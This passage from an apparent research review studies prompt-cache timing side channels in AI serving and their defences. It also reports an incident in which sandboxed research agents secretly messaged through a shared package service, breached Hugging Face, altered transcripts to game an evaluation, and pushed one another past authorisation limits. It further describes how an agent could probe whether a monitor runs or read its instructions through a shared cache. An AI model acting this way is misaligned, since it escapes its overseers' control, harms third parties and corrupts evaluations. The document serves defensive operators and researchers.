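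To compare the sets, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the point at which two sets of measurements differ most:

D = max over t of [F₁(t) − F₂(t)]

F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the shares of responses in the first and second sets that arrived within time t. If 70 percent of the first set but only 30 percent of the second arrived within 0.3 seconds, D is at least 0.4. D is also the advantage of an observer who answers "cached" whenever a response arrives before the best cut-off time.

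Gu and colleagues reported caching only when the gap between the two sets of timings, D, was so large that it would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings in each set, D has to reach nearly 0.3. This makes a false report of caching very unlikely, but a service with a weaker leak could pass, and an advantage of 0.1 would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both stated that users within an organisation shared a cache and that separate organisations did not, and the audit found the same for the chat models it tested. However, its timing test missed DeepSeek's cache. The test found no difference between hits and misses, even though DeepSeek's responses reported how many tokens came from the cache. Those counts showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. The other eight providers where the audit detected nothing may also have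 had caches.

The result for OpenAI also shows that a company's policy may not cover everything it sells. OpenAI promised in its 2024 announcement of prompt caching that organisations would not share caches. That was true of GPT-4o mini, the chat model in the audit, but not of an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers used in searches. Azure's shared cache involved the same embedding model.

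Cache sharing did not make other people's prompts easy to read. When the researchers tried to recover unknown prompts, they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and their own guesses spoiled later measurements. They could confirm a known text fairly well if it was long, but accuracy fell towards chance as prompts became much shorter than 1,000 tokens. For the embedding model at both OpenAI and Azure, the first account had to send its prompt 25 times before the researchers detected anything, perhaps because the providers spread requests over many servers with separate caches. Accuracy was lower on these services than in laboratory studies that used a single server.

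The researchers informed the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI had fixed the embedding model by the time the paper came out.

### How providers divide their caches now

According to Sun and Xiao, commercial services were limiting each cache to a single organisation, workspace or account by November 2026. The main providers' documentation is consistent with this. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* rules out sharing between organisations and, on three of the five platforms it covers, between the workspaces a customer creates within its organisation. Fireworks, one of the seven providers in the Stanford audit, now keeps a separate cache for each account on its shared servers and gives timing attacks as a reason.

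Some services do not separate users' caches by default. On W&B Inference, a model service from the software company Weights & Biases, requests with the same opening may reuse a cache on shared infrastructure unless the customer sets a salt, according to W&B. On the dedicated servers that Fireworks rents out, all requests share one cache by default, even if the customer's application serves many users. Fireworks describes the resulting risk of a timing attack as minor.

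| Service | Who shares a cache by default | How a customer can divide it further |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation, within one processing region | A separate key for each group of requests |
| Anthropic, on its own platform, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry | One workspace | More workspaces |
| Anthropic, on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | One organisation | Only by using another organisation |
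| Fireworks, shared servers | One account | An isolation key |
| Fireworks, dedicated servers | Everyone who uses the deployment | An isolation key |
| W&B Inference | Possibly all customers | A salt |
| vLLM, on an operator's own servers | Everyone who uses the server | A salt |

Few outsiders have tested these policy statements. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no sign that separate accounts with the same provider shared a cache.

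The evidence that caches are isolated between accounts is reasonable but uneven. Fahey's timing test failed to detect OpenAI's cache even within a single account, so its failure to detect one between accounts is weak evidence of isolation. OpenAI's responses provide better evidence, because they reported cached tokens within an account but none between accounts. At Groq, requests that hit the cache were slower on average than those that missed it. Timing a commercial service from outside has become a poor way to study its cache, and later audits rely mainly on the cached-token counts that providers report.

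### When an intermediary merges its customers

Many customers reach a model through an intermediary. OpenRouter, for example, sells access to many companies' models through one account. Other organisations run a gateway, a program that collects requests from many users and forwards them to a provider. In both cases the provider may see only the intermediary's credentials, in which case it treats everyone who uses them as one customer.

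When Fahey sent requests through OpenRouter's own credentials, cache sharing between accounts returned at all three providers. Every Groq response that included a count of cached tokens showed a hit on the other account's text. Fireworks showed a clear difference in timing. At OpenAI, only 4.8 percent of requests produced hits. The sharing disappeared when each OpenRouter customer supplied a separate key from the provider, which suggests that the pooled credentials caused it.

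*KeyPooling* (August 2026) traced the cause more precisely. Its researchers set up five open-source gateways, each with two customers who had their own gateway keys but shared one credential at the provider. They then made four requests and read the number of cached tokens in each response. With OpenAI as the provider, all five gateways gave the same result:

| Request | Cached tokens | What it shows |
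|---|---|---|
| First customer sends a new random text | 0 | The text was not in the cache before |
| Second customer sends the same text | 1,408 | The second customer reads the first one's cache |
| First customer repeats the text | 1,408 | The cache is working |
| Second customer sends an unrelated text | 0 | The service does not report hits for everything |

All five programs also showed sharing when used with Anthropic's models. The researchers had deliberately pooled the credentials, so ten positive results out of ten do not mean that every gateway in use leaks. But none of the five assigns credentials by customer unless its operator configures it to. Three choose a credential separately for each request, so a gateway with several credentials can spread one customer's text over several caches.

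Sharing stopped on the two gateways where the researchers gave each customer an account that the provider treats as separate. Two keys from the same OpenAI organisation use the same cache, so separate keys are not enough. The number of separate accounts is also limited. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, and a customer cannot buy a second OpenAI organisation online. A gateway with 250 customers and 100 workspaces must therefore put three or more customers in at least one workspace.

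A label that identifies the customer can also get lost on the way to the provider. In one test, a request passed through two gateways, and the second overwrote the label added by the first, which restored the sharing between customers. Within a single program, one route to the provider preserved the label and another dropped it. An operator therefore cannot tell from the software's name whether its users are separate, and needs to test each route.

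The same researchers selected 28 widely used models on OpenRouter and tested 24 of them. They found sharing between accounts for 12, which together carried about a third of the traffic to models of this kind. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, and 11 gave inconclusive results. They used a single pair of accounts, so the results cannot show what fraction of requests is exposed. Fahey had told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after he gave it access.

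### An agent and its monitor in one account

Account-level separation protects customers from one another, but it does not separate processes that share an account, such as an agent and its monitor. A provider cannot tell the agent's requests from the monitor's unless the operator marks them differently. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each trust domain, set by whichever layer of the system can distinguish those domains.

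Whether an agent and its monitor share a cache depends on how the operator configures the service. On Anthropic's platform, the operator can separate their caches by putting them in different workspaces. On a private vLLM server, any request can match cache entries from any other until someone sets cache salts. An operator that sends both through one gateway with one provider credential may have given them a shared cache without noticing, even if each has its own gateway key.

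The operator must also control the value that separates customers. In the KeyPooling tests, labels that customers chose for themselves kept them apart only as long as nobody copied another customer's label. A gateway that derived the label from the customer's verified identity, and ignored whatever the customer supplied, did not have this weakness. For an agent, the harness or gateway should therefore set the salt, and nothing the agent writes should be able to change it.

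OpenAI's optional key is harder to assess. The company's guide says the key "separates cache reuse between groups of requests", but for newer models it mostly describes the benefit as separate "cache accounting", meaning the token counts and the bill. Separate accounting would hide a cache hit from anyone who reads the counts, though someone who measures response times might still detect it unless the stored results are separate too. In three trials with OpenAI's service, the KeyPooling researchers found that separate keys removed hits between customers, but they measured token counts, not response times. They also noted that, at the time, OpenAI documented the key as a way to route requests, not as a form of access control.

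Cache sharing that remains within an account can reveal more than sharing among strangers. A cache hit shows that someone sharing the cache sent a particular text, but not who, so a sender among thousands of customers is anonymous. If an agent shares the cache only with a monitor, however, a hit on text the agent has not sent points to the monitor. KeyPooling more generally advises operators to treat a small pool as a more serious disclosure than a large one.

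Several ordinary features of these services reduce the risk. A prefix cache holds one model's intermediate results, so an agent and a monitor that run on different models cannot match each other's entries. Prompts are cached only if they meet a minimum length, which is 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's newer models and 512 on Anthropic's. The service reports the number of cached tokens to the harness, which need not show it to the agent. None of the audits tested an agent and a monitor in one account, so they establish only that the standard boundary does not separate the two.

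### What an outside audit cannot see

An audit of this kind can examine only what a company sells. Developers also train new models and let employees use unreleased ones on internal clusters, which outsiders cannot buy access to. The public documentation does not describe how companies divide caches on those clusters. OpenAI monitors its research agents internally, so auditors cannot learn from its public service how well its caches separate the monitor from the agents.

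Detection systems are just as hard to observe. A provider may log unusual patterns of requests, compare accounts, or wait before acting, so an auditor whose requests all go through cannot tell whether anyone noticed them. The audits therefore cannot show how likely a provider is to catch someone trying to exploit a shared cache.

Even on public services, a negative result may mean that the provider keeps accounts separate, that the cached text has expired, or that the second request reached a different server. To guard against the last two possibilities, the KeyPooling researchers checked that the first customer could still read its own text. If it could not, they counted the test as inconclusive, as happened with many of their OpenRouter tests. The Stanford audit had no such check on individual requests and relied on large samples instead.

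Audits also go out of date, and the services in the Stanford audit have since changed their caches, models and retention times. In 2024, OpenAI typically cleared cached text after 5 to 10 minutes without use. On its newer models the minimum is 30 minutes, and customers can pay for 12 hours, so a cache hit can now reflect something sent much earlier in the day.

People inside a company could settle much of this with ordinary records. The KeyPooling paper recommends that providers log which account, label and route each cache lookup used. An operator can run a simpler check on its own systems by placing a unique marker in a protected prompt, such as a monitor's instructions, and testing whether requests from the agent's side of the boundary ever produce a cache hit on that prompt.

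## What incidents and tests with AI agents have shown

Human researchers planned nearly all the attacks described so far. They knew which leak they were looking for, picked machines where it might appear, and gave their programs an accurate clock. An agent in a sandbox would have to come across a leak while working on something else, and would need a reason to pursue it. The fullest evidence of how agents behave in that position comes from an isolation failure at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that began with an ordinary piece of shared software.

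### The shared package service

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI intends most of its research agents to work alone, but provides a tool for delegating work to other agents on a fraction of tasks. In May and June the company trained several new research models, and in many of the training environments it did not allow agents to contact each other or use the internet. But agents in separate sandboxes installed software from the same copy of the internal package service.

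Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. As they understand it, nobody had designed the service to keep its users' activity separate. The service was therefore a side channel, because an agent could notice what others were installing even before any of them tried to communicate. It became a covert channel once agents began leaving messages in it, using only the permissions they already had for installing software. OpenAI calls such contacts "side channels", although both parties were cooperating. Some agents also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet.

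The first message dates from 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, which erased the message board's contents, though the people leading that response did not know about the board. Evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board. OpenAI began to uncover the full extent of the problem only after a security alert on 19 July, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen the messages.

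Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

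Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face primarily to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the tasks asked for. But they believed, from a public paper about the evaluation, that a model would also read their transcripts and reject any answer found in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check in its own version. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage.

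This finding rests mostly on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also altered about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI gives a similar account of the agents' reasoning, but its report drew partly on the METR investigation, so the two accounts are not independent. The number of messages is more certain than the motive, since the investigators had a copy of the board.

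OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced its systems' permanent permissions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also set clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. Monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running during the July evaluation. OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in that evaluation, trains or takes tests with tools. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring.

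### Ordinary faults and hardware leaks

Configuration errors have caused other failures. OpenAI reports that a setup mistake let models reach the internet during evaluations that should have been offline, run by Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October.

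The evidence of agents using hardware leaks comes from deliberate tests. Tom's Hardware reported that in containment tests OpenAI described in October 2026, agents passed test secrets between supposedly isolated tasks through shared hardware. The agents had been told to look for gaps and were working under favourable conditions.

A result of this kind shows that agents can use such a leak, which previously had only been inferred from human-run studies. It does not show how likely an agent is to look for one unprompted. The agents in July had no need to, because the package service was much more convenient. It stored each message until somebody read it, and many sandboxes could reach it, whereas a signal through a processor reaches only a program that shares the hardware and is listening at the time.

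Hardware channels would have been fast enough for two agents on one machine to hold a conversation. A 200-character message takes 1,600 bits. The fastest channel that Gu and colleagues measured between partitions of a graphics chip would deliver it in about a second, and the channel between separate chips in one server would take 80 seconds. A message board for 1,200 agents would be much harder to run this way, because most of them would not share a machine at any given moment.

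The incidents don't prove that agents outside tests never use hardware leaks. OpenAI took weeks to understand what was going on even though the package service kept a record of what the agents wrote. Two agents that signalled through a shared processor might leave no record. Agents may also turn to hardware more often as operators close the easier routes. For now, though, an operator with limited time has better reason to look for forgotten shared services and configuration errors, since these have already caused serious harm.

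### Whether sandboxing is enough

The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses the incident in a September post, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), where he says he is mostly trying to referee other people's arguments. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left one another instructions that changed what the recipients did. He then asks the reader to replace the package service with email, chat or shared documents, and the sandboxed training runs with personal assistants belonging to different people. The result has everything needed for a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next.

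OpenAI's account contains an example of such influence. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that it lacked the authority. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents read the board but refused to take part.

Green's example shows a limit of sandboxing that is separate from leaks, because the messages arrive through a permitted channel. A sandbox can restrict which messages reach the agent, but it cannot control how the agent responds to them. An agent in training may be able to do without outside messages, but a personal assistant that could not read email would be of little use.

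In July, several other security experts had already told Alspach (2026) that developers may need to test the most capable models in environments cut off completely from the outside (*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). This would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped the agents from communicating with each other, because they were exchanging messages inside OpenAI's network before they found a way to the internet.

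A few weeks before Green's post, Cotra took a different view. She told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. She wants developers and governments to work out how to train models that don't want to cheat on tests, and to agree on minimum standards. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* similarly criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

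Cotra's argument is persuasive for software, where the agents found previously unknown flaws, but weaker for leaks that depend on shared resources. However capable an agent becomes, it cannot measure another program's use of a processor if the two do not share that processor. An operator that stops sharing a resource altogether therefore gains protection that lasts as models improve, as long as the separation is real.

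Changing the agents' motives would not be enough either. OpenAI found that models in the same evaluation were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the harness and instructions from its public ChatGPT product. But a hundredfold reduction in a group of 700 attackers would still leave seven, and a single agent started the main message board.

### What an operator can withhold from an agent

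The experiments on shared servers and processors relied on conditions that an operator controls. The table lists four of these conditions and gives examples of how an agent might regain each one.

| What the researchers had | How an operator can withhold it | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| A precise clock for the model server's replies | The harness leaves response times and cached-token counts out of what the agent sees | Code in the sandbox that can call the model server directly |
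| Freedom to send many requests and choose their wording | Only the harness may call the model, and it limits the number of calls | Helper agents whose whole prompt the agent can write |
| A cache shared with the target | The harness or gateway gives the monitor a separate salt or account | An intermediary that merges the accounts |
| A host shared with the target | The monitor and the sandboxes run on separate machines | Scheduling software that puts them back together |

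The way agents are usually set up already prevents much of this. A guess about a monitor's instructions can match the cache only at the start of a prompt, where an agent's harness normally puts the agent's own instructions. To test a guess, the agent would need another way to send requests, such as a password for the model server that someone left in its sandbox.

Limits on requests matter because guessing even one token can take thousands of requests, as PromptPeek showed. Separate limits for each agent offer less protection if agents can share their findings, as they did in July, so the operator would have to count requests across the whole group.

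Clocks are the hardest thing to withhold from an agent. A harness can easily hide the model server's response times, but the code that an agent runs can normally read the computer's clock. *Side-channels*, a short post on confining AI systems, argues that an operator can stop a program from learning about the world outside its sandbox, but only by running it without a clock, a network connection or any source of randomness, on hardware that corrects memory errors. The program's results would then be the same whatever happened outside.

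A commenter on *Side-channels* objects that leaks also carry information into a sandbox, citing Spectre. This is true of ordinary computers, but it doesn't refute the argument. Such attacks usually depend on timing memory accesses, which a program that can't measure time couldn't do.

The post is about an AI system trained for one specific task. Most agents could not work under these conditions. A coding agent has to measure how fast a program runs, download software and test code that does several things at once. An operator might give it a less precise clock instead, but some leaks are large enough to detect even then. In Sun and Xiao's test, a cache hit made other requests finish about 68 milliseconds earlier. A clock that showed only whole seconds would still show the difference in about 7 percent of measurements.

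Separate hosts are the more dependable protection against leaks through a processor because they work even if the agent has a clock. The hosts must stay separate, however, and agents at OpenAI found something that their supposedly separate sandboxes shared.

### What agents could learn about users, monitors and oversight

The July incident shows that agents can learn about other users' activity when a shared service displays it. The other users in that case were agents belonging to the same company, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. The idea that an agent could recover a customer's prompts from a shared model server is still an inference from studies in which people wrote the attack and had direct access to the server. That inference is reasonable for an agent with similar access but weak for one that can reach the model only through its harness.

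As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured an agent learning anything about its monitor through a model server. The closest experiments, on chatbots' system prompts and on an agent's own approval rule, did not target a monitor.

The incident can't fill this gap, because the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running and the agents had none to detect. The agents firmly believed in a reviewer that did not exist, and hundreds of them spent days preparing for its judgement. This suggests that they had no reliable source of information about how OpenAI was assessing them at the time.

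A developer could measure the risk fairly easily by switching a monitor on in a randomly chosen half of an agent's sessions and asking the agent in each session whether the monitor was running. If the agent said "yes" in 600 of 1,000 monitored sessions and 500 of 1,000 unmonitored ones, its advantage, the difference between the two rates, would be 0.1. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but with only 100 sessions of each kind, it could easily be an accident. The test would have to run on the developer's real servers, and a low score would apply only to that setup and to agents no better at detecting the monitor than the one tested.

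The July agents relied on a published description to learn how agents are overseen, which is much simpler than using a side channel. An agent can learn what its operator checks from papers, public code, error messages and refusal notices. These sources can reveal far more than a few milliseconds of delay, and the agent needs no special access to read them. None of the incidents provides a measurement of whether an agent could work out how often reviews take place or how soon they follow an action.

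Secrecy about oversight has its own risks. The July agents already had answers that would have passed, but they attacked Hugging Face partly because they were wrong about how OpenAI would check them. If they had known how they would be checked, they might have cheated on the test without attacking Hugging Face, though the cheating would still have spoiled the evaluation. Schroeder de Witt is concerned that strategic agents can do great harm with a few accurate bits of information, but in this case a false belief contributed to the harm.

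## What the defences cost

Operators share caches and machines to save money, so most ways of separating an agent from its monitor give up part of that saving. Defences can also delay requests. One measure adds about a microsecond to a request, and another can add several seconds.

### A salt for each trust domain

A salt needs to be added only to the hash of a prompt's first block, because the hashes of all later blocks depend on that first hash. In KVGov, Addagada's proposed system, the server derives each customer's salt from a secret key so that nobody can guess it. This took 1.3 microseconds longer per request than an ordinary hash, which is negligible compared with a response time of tens of milliseconds.

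The real cost is lost reuse. Suppose a service receives 1,000 million input tokens a day. Half of them come from the cache, and a fifth of those hits, 100 million tokens, reuse text that another trust domain sent. Without salts, the server computes the other 500 million tokens. With a salt for each domain, it also has to compute the 100 million that used to cross between domains, so the total rises to 600 million, or 20 percent more. In general, if h is the share of input tokens that come from the cache and c is the share of those hits that cross domains, the increase is

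hc / (1 − h)

The increase grows quickly with h. A deployment of agents with h = 0.9 would compute 180 percent more tokens if a fifth of its hits crossed domains. But agents mostly reuse their own earlier prompts, and if only one hit in a hundred crossed domains, the increase would be 9 percent. All these figures are for prefill only, because salting doesn't change the amount of computation needed to generate the answer.

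The number of cache hits between users depends on what people use the service for. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured reuse in three public collections of prompts. The last column below gives the formula's results for those figures, assuming they are shares of input tokens.

| Collection | Reuse within a user | Reuse between users | Extra prefill if reuse between users stops |
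|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| Multi-turn chats | 31% | 9% | 16% |
| Prompts for many different tasks | 0% | 63% | 171% |

The formula can overstate the loss, because each domain soon caches its own copy of popular text. Suppose ten domains each send the same instructions 100 times. With one shared cache, the first request misses and the other 999 hit, including 900 that reuse another domain's text. With salts, each domain misses once, so the service loses 9 hits rather than 900. The loss stays this small only if the cache has room for all ten copies. Otherwise, they push out other text and the loss grows.

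Giving each user a separate cache slowed responses more on larger models and under heavier load. Chu and colleagues found that it raised the time to first token by 2 to 9 percent for a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8 to 39 percent for one with 70 billion. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, had 64 users share one long opening on a model with 8 billion parameters. At 8 requests a second, separate caches raised the typical wait from 86 to 88 milliseconds. At 16 requests a second, the repeated work overloaded the chip and the wait rose from 542 to 1,858 milliseconds. An operator with spare capacity may hardly notice the delay from salting, while one that runs its servers close to their limit may need more servers.

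For an agent and its monitor, c is usually close to zero. Their prompts begin with different instructions, so neither could reuse much of the other's text even with a shared salt, and giving the monitor a separate salt adds almost no computation. The exception is a monitor that runs on the agent's own model and reads the agent's prompt before its own instructions. This monitor could reuse the agent's cache, so a separate salt would make the server process the agent's whole prompt a second time. Later checks could reuse the monitor's own cache, and the server would have to process only what the agent had done since the previous check.

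A salt does not prevent every leak. Members of the same trust domain can still detect each other's text, and requests with different salts still compete for the same chip, so an agent might notice that the server has become busier.

### Sharing only text that seems safe

Several researchers have tried to preserve some cache reuse between users. SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, treats every new cache entry as private until a background check clears it. Simple pattern matching catches phone numbers and email addresses in about a tenth of a millisecond. A small language model then looks for less obvious private details, which takes about 0.12 seconds, and the model that serves the customers decides the doubtful cases, which are fewer than 8 percent of requests. Users don't wait for these checks, because a slow check only delays when other users may reuse the entry.

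In long conversations with DeepSeek-R1, separate caches raised the time to first token by 118 percent compared with full sharing, and SafeKV raised it by 34 percent. Across the workloads Chu and colleagues tried, SafeKV processed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many tokens per second as separate caches. However, when all users had the same system prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the much simpler rule of sharing only the system prompt performed slightly better than SafeKV.

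Pennas and colleagues got worse results from SafeKV, though they tested a version they had to rebuild because the code was not public. The small model took 2.6 seconds per check when it ran on the same chip as the main model. It also used memory that the cache needed, and in one test SafeKV reused less text than separate caches did. SafeKV did much better when the checks ran on their own chip, but the operator has to pay for that chip.

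SafeKV protects only what its checks flag as private. The small model was about 97 percent accurate on simple requests but only about 50 percent accurate on longer ones where the private detail depended on context. The strongest serving models raised accuracy on the longer requests to more than 90 percent. SafeKV also makes an entry private again if its pattern of use looks suspicious, but Chu and colleagues describe the trigger inconsistently, as a sudden spread of use across many accounts in one passage and as many hits from few accounts in another.

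A more basic problem for an agent's operator is that SafeKV checks for personal data, and a monitor's instructions normally contain none. SafeKV would probably clear the instructions for sharing, and the agent could then test whether they were in the cache.

CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues propose, tracks who reuses cached text, regardless of what the text means. The server records which user created each cache entry. When a different user first matches an entry, the request goes ahead at full speed, but the server marks the entry. After that, other users can reuse text beyond it only if they sent that text themselves. This takes 0.007 milliseconds per request and 32 bytes per entry. On average, performance stayed within 5 to 10 percent of full sharing, and responses came up to 30 percent sooner than with separate caches.

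Pennas and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for this design, with two exceptions. The design doesn't protect the first entry of a prompt, or text that an observer guesses correctly before any other user has reused it. They argue that both cases are rare. In four collections of real prompts, at most 1.35 percent of prompts had private details in the first entry, and a language model guessed the details correctly at the first attempt in about 3 percent. CacheSolidarity protected about 96 percent of prompts, and their version of SafeKV protected 97 percent.

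The second exception matters much more when an observer already has a text and only wants to know whether someone sent it, because that observer's first guess is always the right one. Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity after correcting a fault in the public code that left old marks on reused memory. They detected the first match between users with an advantage of 0.98. The marks alone gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, because whether an entry carries a mark depends on what other users have sent.

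CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection to save computation when a busy server makes hits and misses hard to tell apart. The switch relies on the response times of the matching requests. Sun and Xiao's experiments with recorded traffic suggest that this is the wrong signal, because other requests still revealed cached texts at loads where the matching request's own timing was nearly useless. They kept the protection on throughout their tests because the public code lacked the switch, so the full design might perform worse than their results show.

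As a compromise between salting and sharing, Addagada proposes adding the salt at the point in the prompt where private text begins, so that all customers could reuse a common opening while everything after it stayed separate. For a 2,119-token prompt whose first 2,000 tokens are common, Addagada estimates that this would keep 93 percent of the time that full sharing saves. Addagada extrapolated this estimate from response times on an unprotected server, and measuring the actual saving would require a new setting in vLLM. The common opening would also remain detectable, which is harmless for a public template that thousands of customers use, but an operator should not treat a monitor's instructions as a common opening.

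Addagada tested KVGov's protection only in simulation, where attacks always failed because the salts made a match impossible by construction. The simulation is more informative about clearing the cache after each session, which has less overhead. Under that defence, one kind of attack still succeeded in 19.5 percent of trials and another in 9.8 percent, because an observer could act while the session was still open.

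### Making a hit look like a miss

Another group of defences keeps the cache shared and disguises its effect on response times. Mirage, built by Yan and Zhang, counts how many different continuations a user tries after a protected opening. By default it answers the first one at full speed. If a second follows soon after, Mirage delays every token of the answer by the same amount, so that it arrives about as late as a slow uncached answer would.

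Mirage adds little delay for ordinary users. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a first request to a protected text took 150 milliseconds, compared with 149 without any defence, and only requests that looked like an attack took 418. On a larger model, Mirage cut the success rate of a token-guessing attack from 92 percent of its targets to 0.2 percent. Because the chip doesn't repeat any work, Mirage also performs well under heavy load. In the test with 64 users and 16 requests a second, the typical wait was 611 milliseconds, compared with 542 on the unprotected server and 1,777 with SafeKV.

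Legitimate users can trigger the delay too. When all users drew on a single allowance, Mirage delayed 93 percent of honest requests to a shared document, and their typical wait rose from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Giving each user a separate allowance removed these false alarms in a simulation, but it presumably also gives an observer with several accounts one undelayed guess per account.

Yan and Zhang's security proof deals with the answer to the observer's own guess, including the gaps between its tokens. It assumes that every guess counts against the same protected opening, that the times to first token after hits and misses differ by a total variation distance of at most δ, and that the later gaps reveal nothing further. Under these assumptions, no test of a delayed answer has an advantage above δ. To recover a secret of H bits almost without error, an observer who gets N undelayed guesses,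 each revealing at most one bit, then needs at least

N + (H − N)/δ

guesses. Yan and Zhang estimate that δ is about 0.06. With one undelayed guess, a secret of 20 bits would take at least 1 + 19/0.06 ≈ 318 guesses, compared with at least 20 on an unprotected server. But for a secret of one bit, the formula gives 1. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a monitor with known instructions has been active, may need only the guess that Mirage doesn't delay. Operators can choose to delay the first guess as well, but then every ordinary request to a protected text takes about 417 milliseconds.

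The estimate of δ is also uncertain. It comes from a classifier that scored 0.53 at telling hits from misses, where 0.5 is chance. Yan and Zhang convert this score with the formula 2 × 0.53 − 1, which gives 0.06. The formula is valid for accuracy, but their score measures how well the classifier ranks hits above misses. On the 14-billion-parameter model, one classifier reached 0.63, for which the same formula would give 0.26.

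An observer might get more undelayed guesses by waiting several minutes between them. In a worst-case test that assumed the target text stayed in the cache throughout, this approach succeeded 76.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent by chance. Yan and Zhang consider the assumption unrealistic because other customers' requests would soon push the text out. Their argument is weaker for services that promise to keep cached text for half an hour or longer.

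The proof does not cover effects on the observer's other requests. Mirage shuffles the answers to simultaneous guesses about the same protected opening, so that their order reveals nothing, but it answers a request with unrelated text as soon as the answer is ready. After a cache hit, the chip moves straight on to the next customer's work, which is why Mirage performs so well under load. Sun and Xiao used other requests to detect this saved time. They did not test Mirage, but nothing in its design would stop those requests from starting earlier, so the leak very probably remains.

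### Delaying every answer

An operator could add a random delay to every answer. In Addagada's simulation, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds almost completely stopped one timing attack. When Sun and Xiao added the same noise to their recordings from an idle server, the attacker's advantage for texts of 1,024 tokens or more stayed at about 0.99. The noise became insignificant when they averaged many responses, because a cache hit shifts all the requests behind it by the same amount, while each random delay is different.

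Sun and Xiao derived a lower limit on the delay that an operator would need. Suppose a hit makes later requests finish s milliseconds earlier, the server delays each answer by a random time with mean μ (following an exponential distribution), and the observer compares two groups of k answers. The observer's advantage is then at least

1 − e^(−ks/2μ)

For a saving of 69 milliseconds and groups of eight, holding the observer's advantage to 0.1 requires a mean delay of at least 2.6 seconds, 38 times the saving it is meant to hide. A simpler observer, who only averaged the times of the later answers, was easier to defeat. Cutting that observer's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server still took mean delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the cached text and how the requests filled each processing step. A person waiting for a chatbot would notice such delays, and an agent that calls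 its model several hundred times in one turn could lose many minutes.

Releasing answers on a schedule works better than adding random delays, but it still adds more time than it saves. Sun and Xiao tried a method that predicts when each answer should be ready and slows the schedule down after every wrong prediction. Even with an ideal predictor on an idle server, answers that used cached text arrived 10 to 12 milliseconds later than with salts, so customers would have been better off with separate caches. With recorded traffic from other customers, the method met its target in only two of eight tests, and in those two the answers arrived more than half a second later than with salts.

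To hide cache hits exactly, the server has to make every processing step last as long as it would have without the cache. It can only estimate that duration, so it must add a little extra waiting time to each step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. Sun and Xiao tried this with the main calculations of a model with 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, making every step 2.3 percent longer than normal removed the detectable leak. When they repeated the experiment, three of four settings still leaked, with an advantage between 0.19 and 0.57, because the timer ran late by an amount that varied by a few microseconds depending on how long the chip had been idle.

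This waiting continues for as long as the server is busy, while a hit on 1,024 tokens saves 68 milliseconds once. If the server's estimate of each step is uncertain by 0.13 percent, and every step might contain a hit, the extra waiting uses up the 68 milliseconds in about 50 seconds. If the uncertainty is 16 percent, it does so in less than half a second. More frequent hits mean less extra waiting per hit, but under the theorem on shared savings customers still can't receive any of the benefit. The provider is left with idle chips, which are useful mainly for saving energy.

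### Separate hosts, threads and clocks

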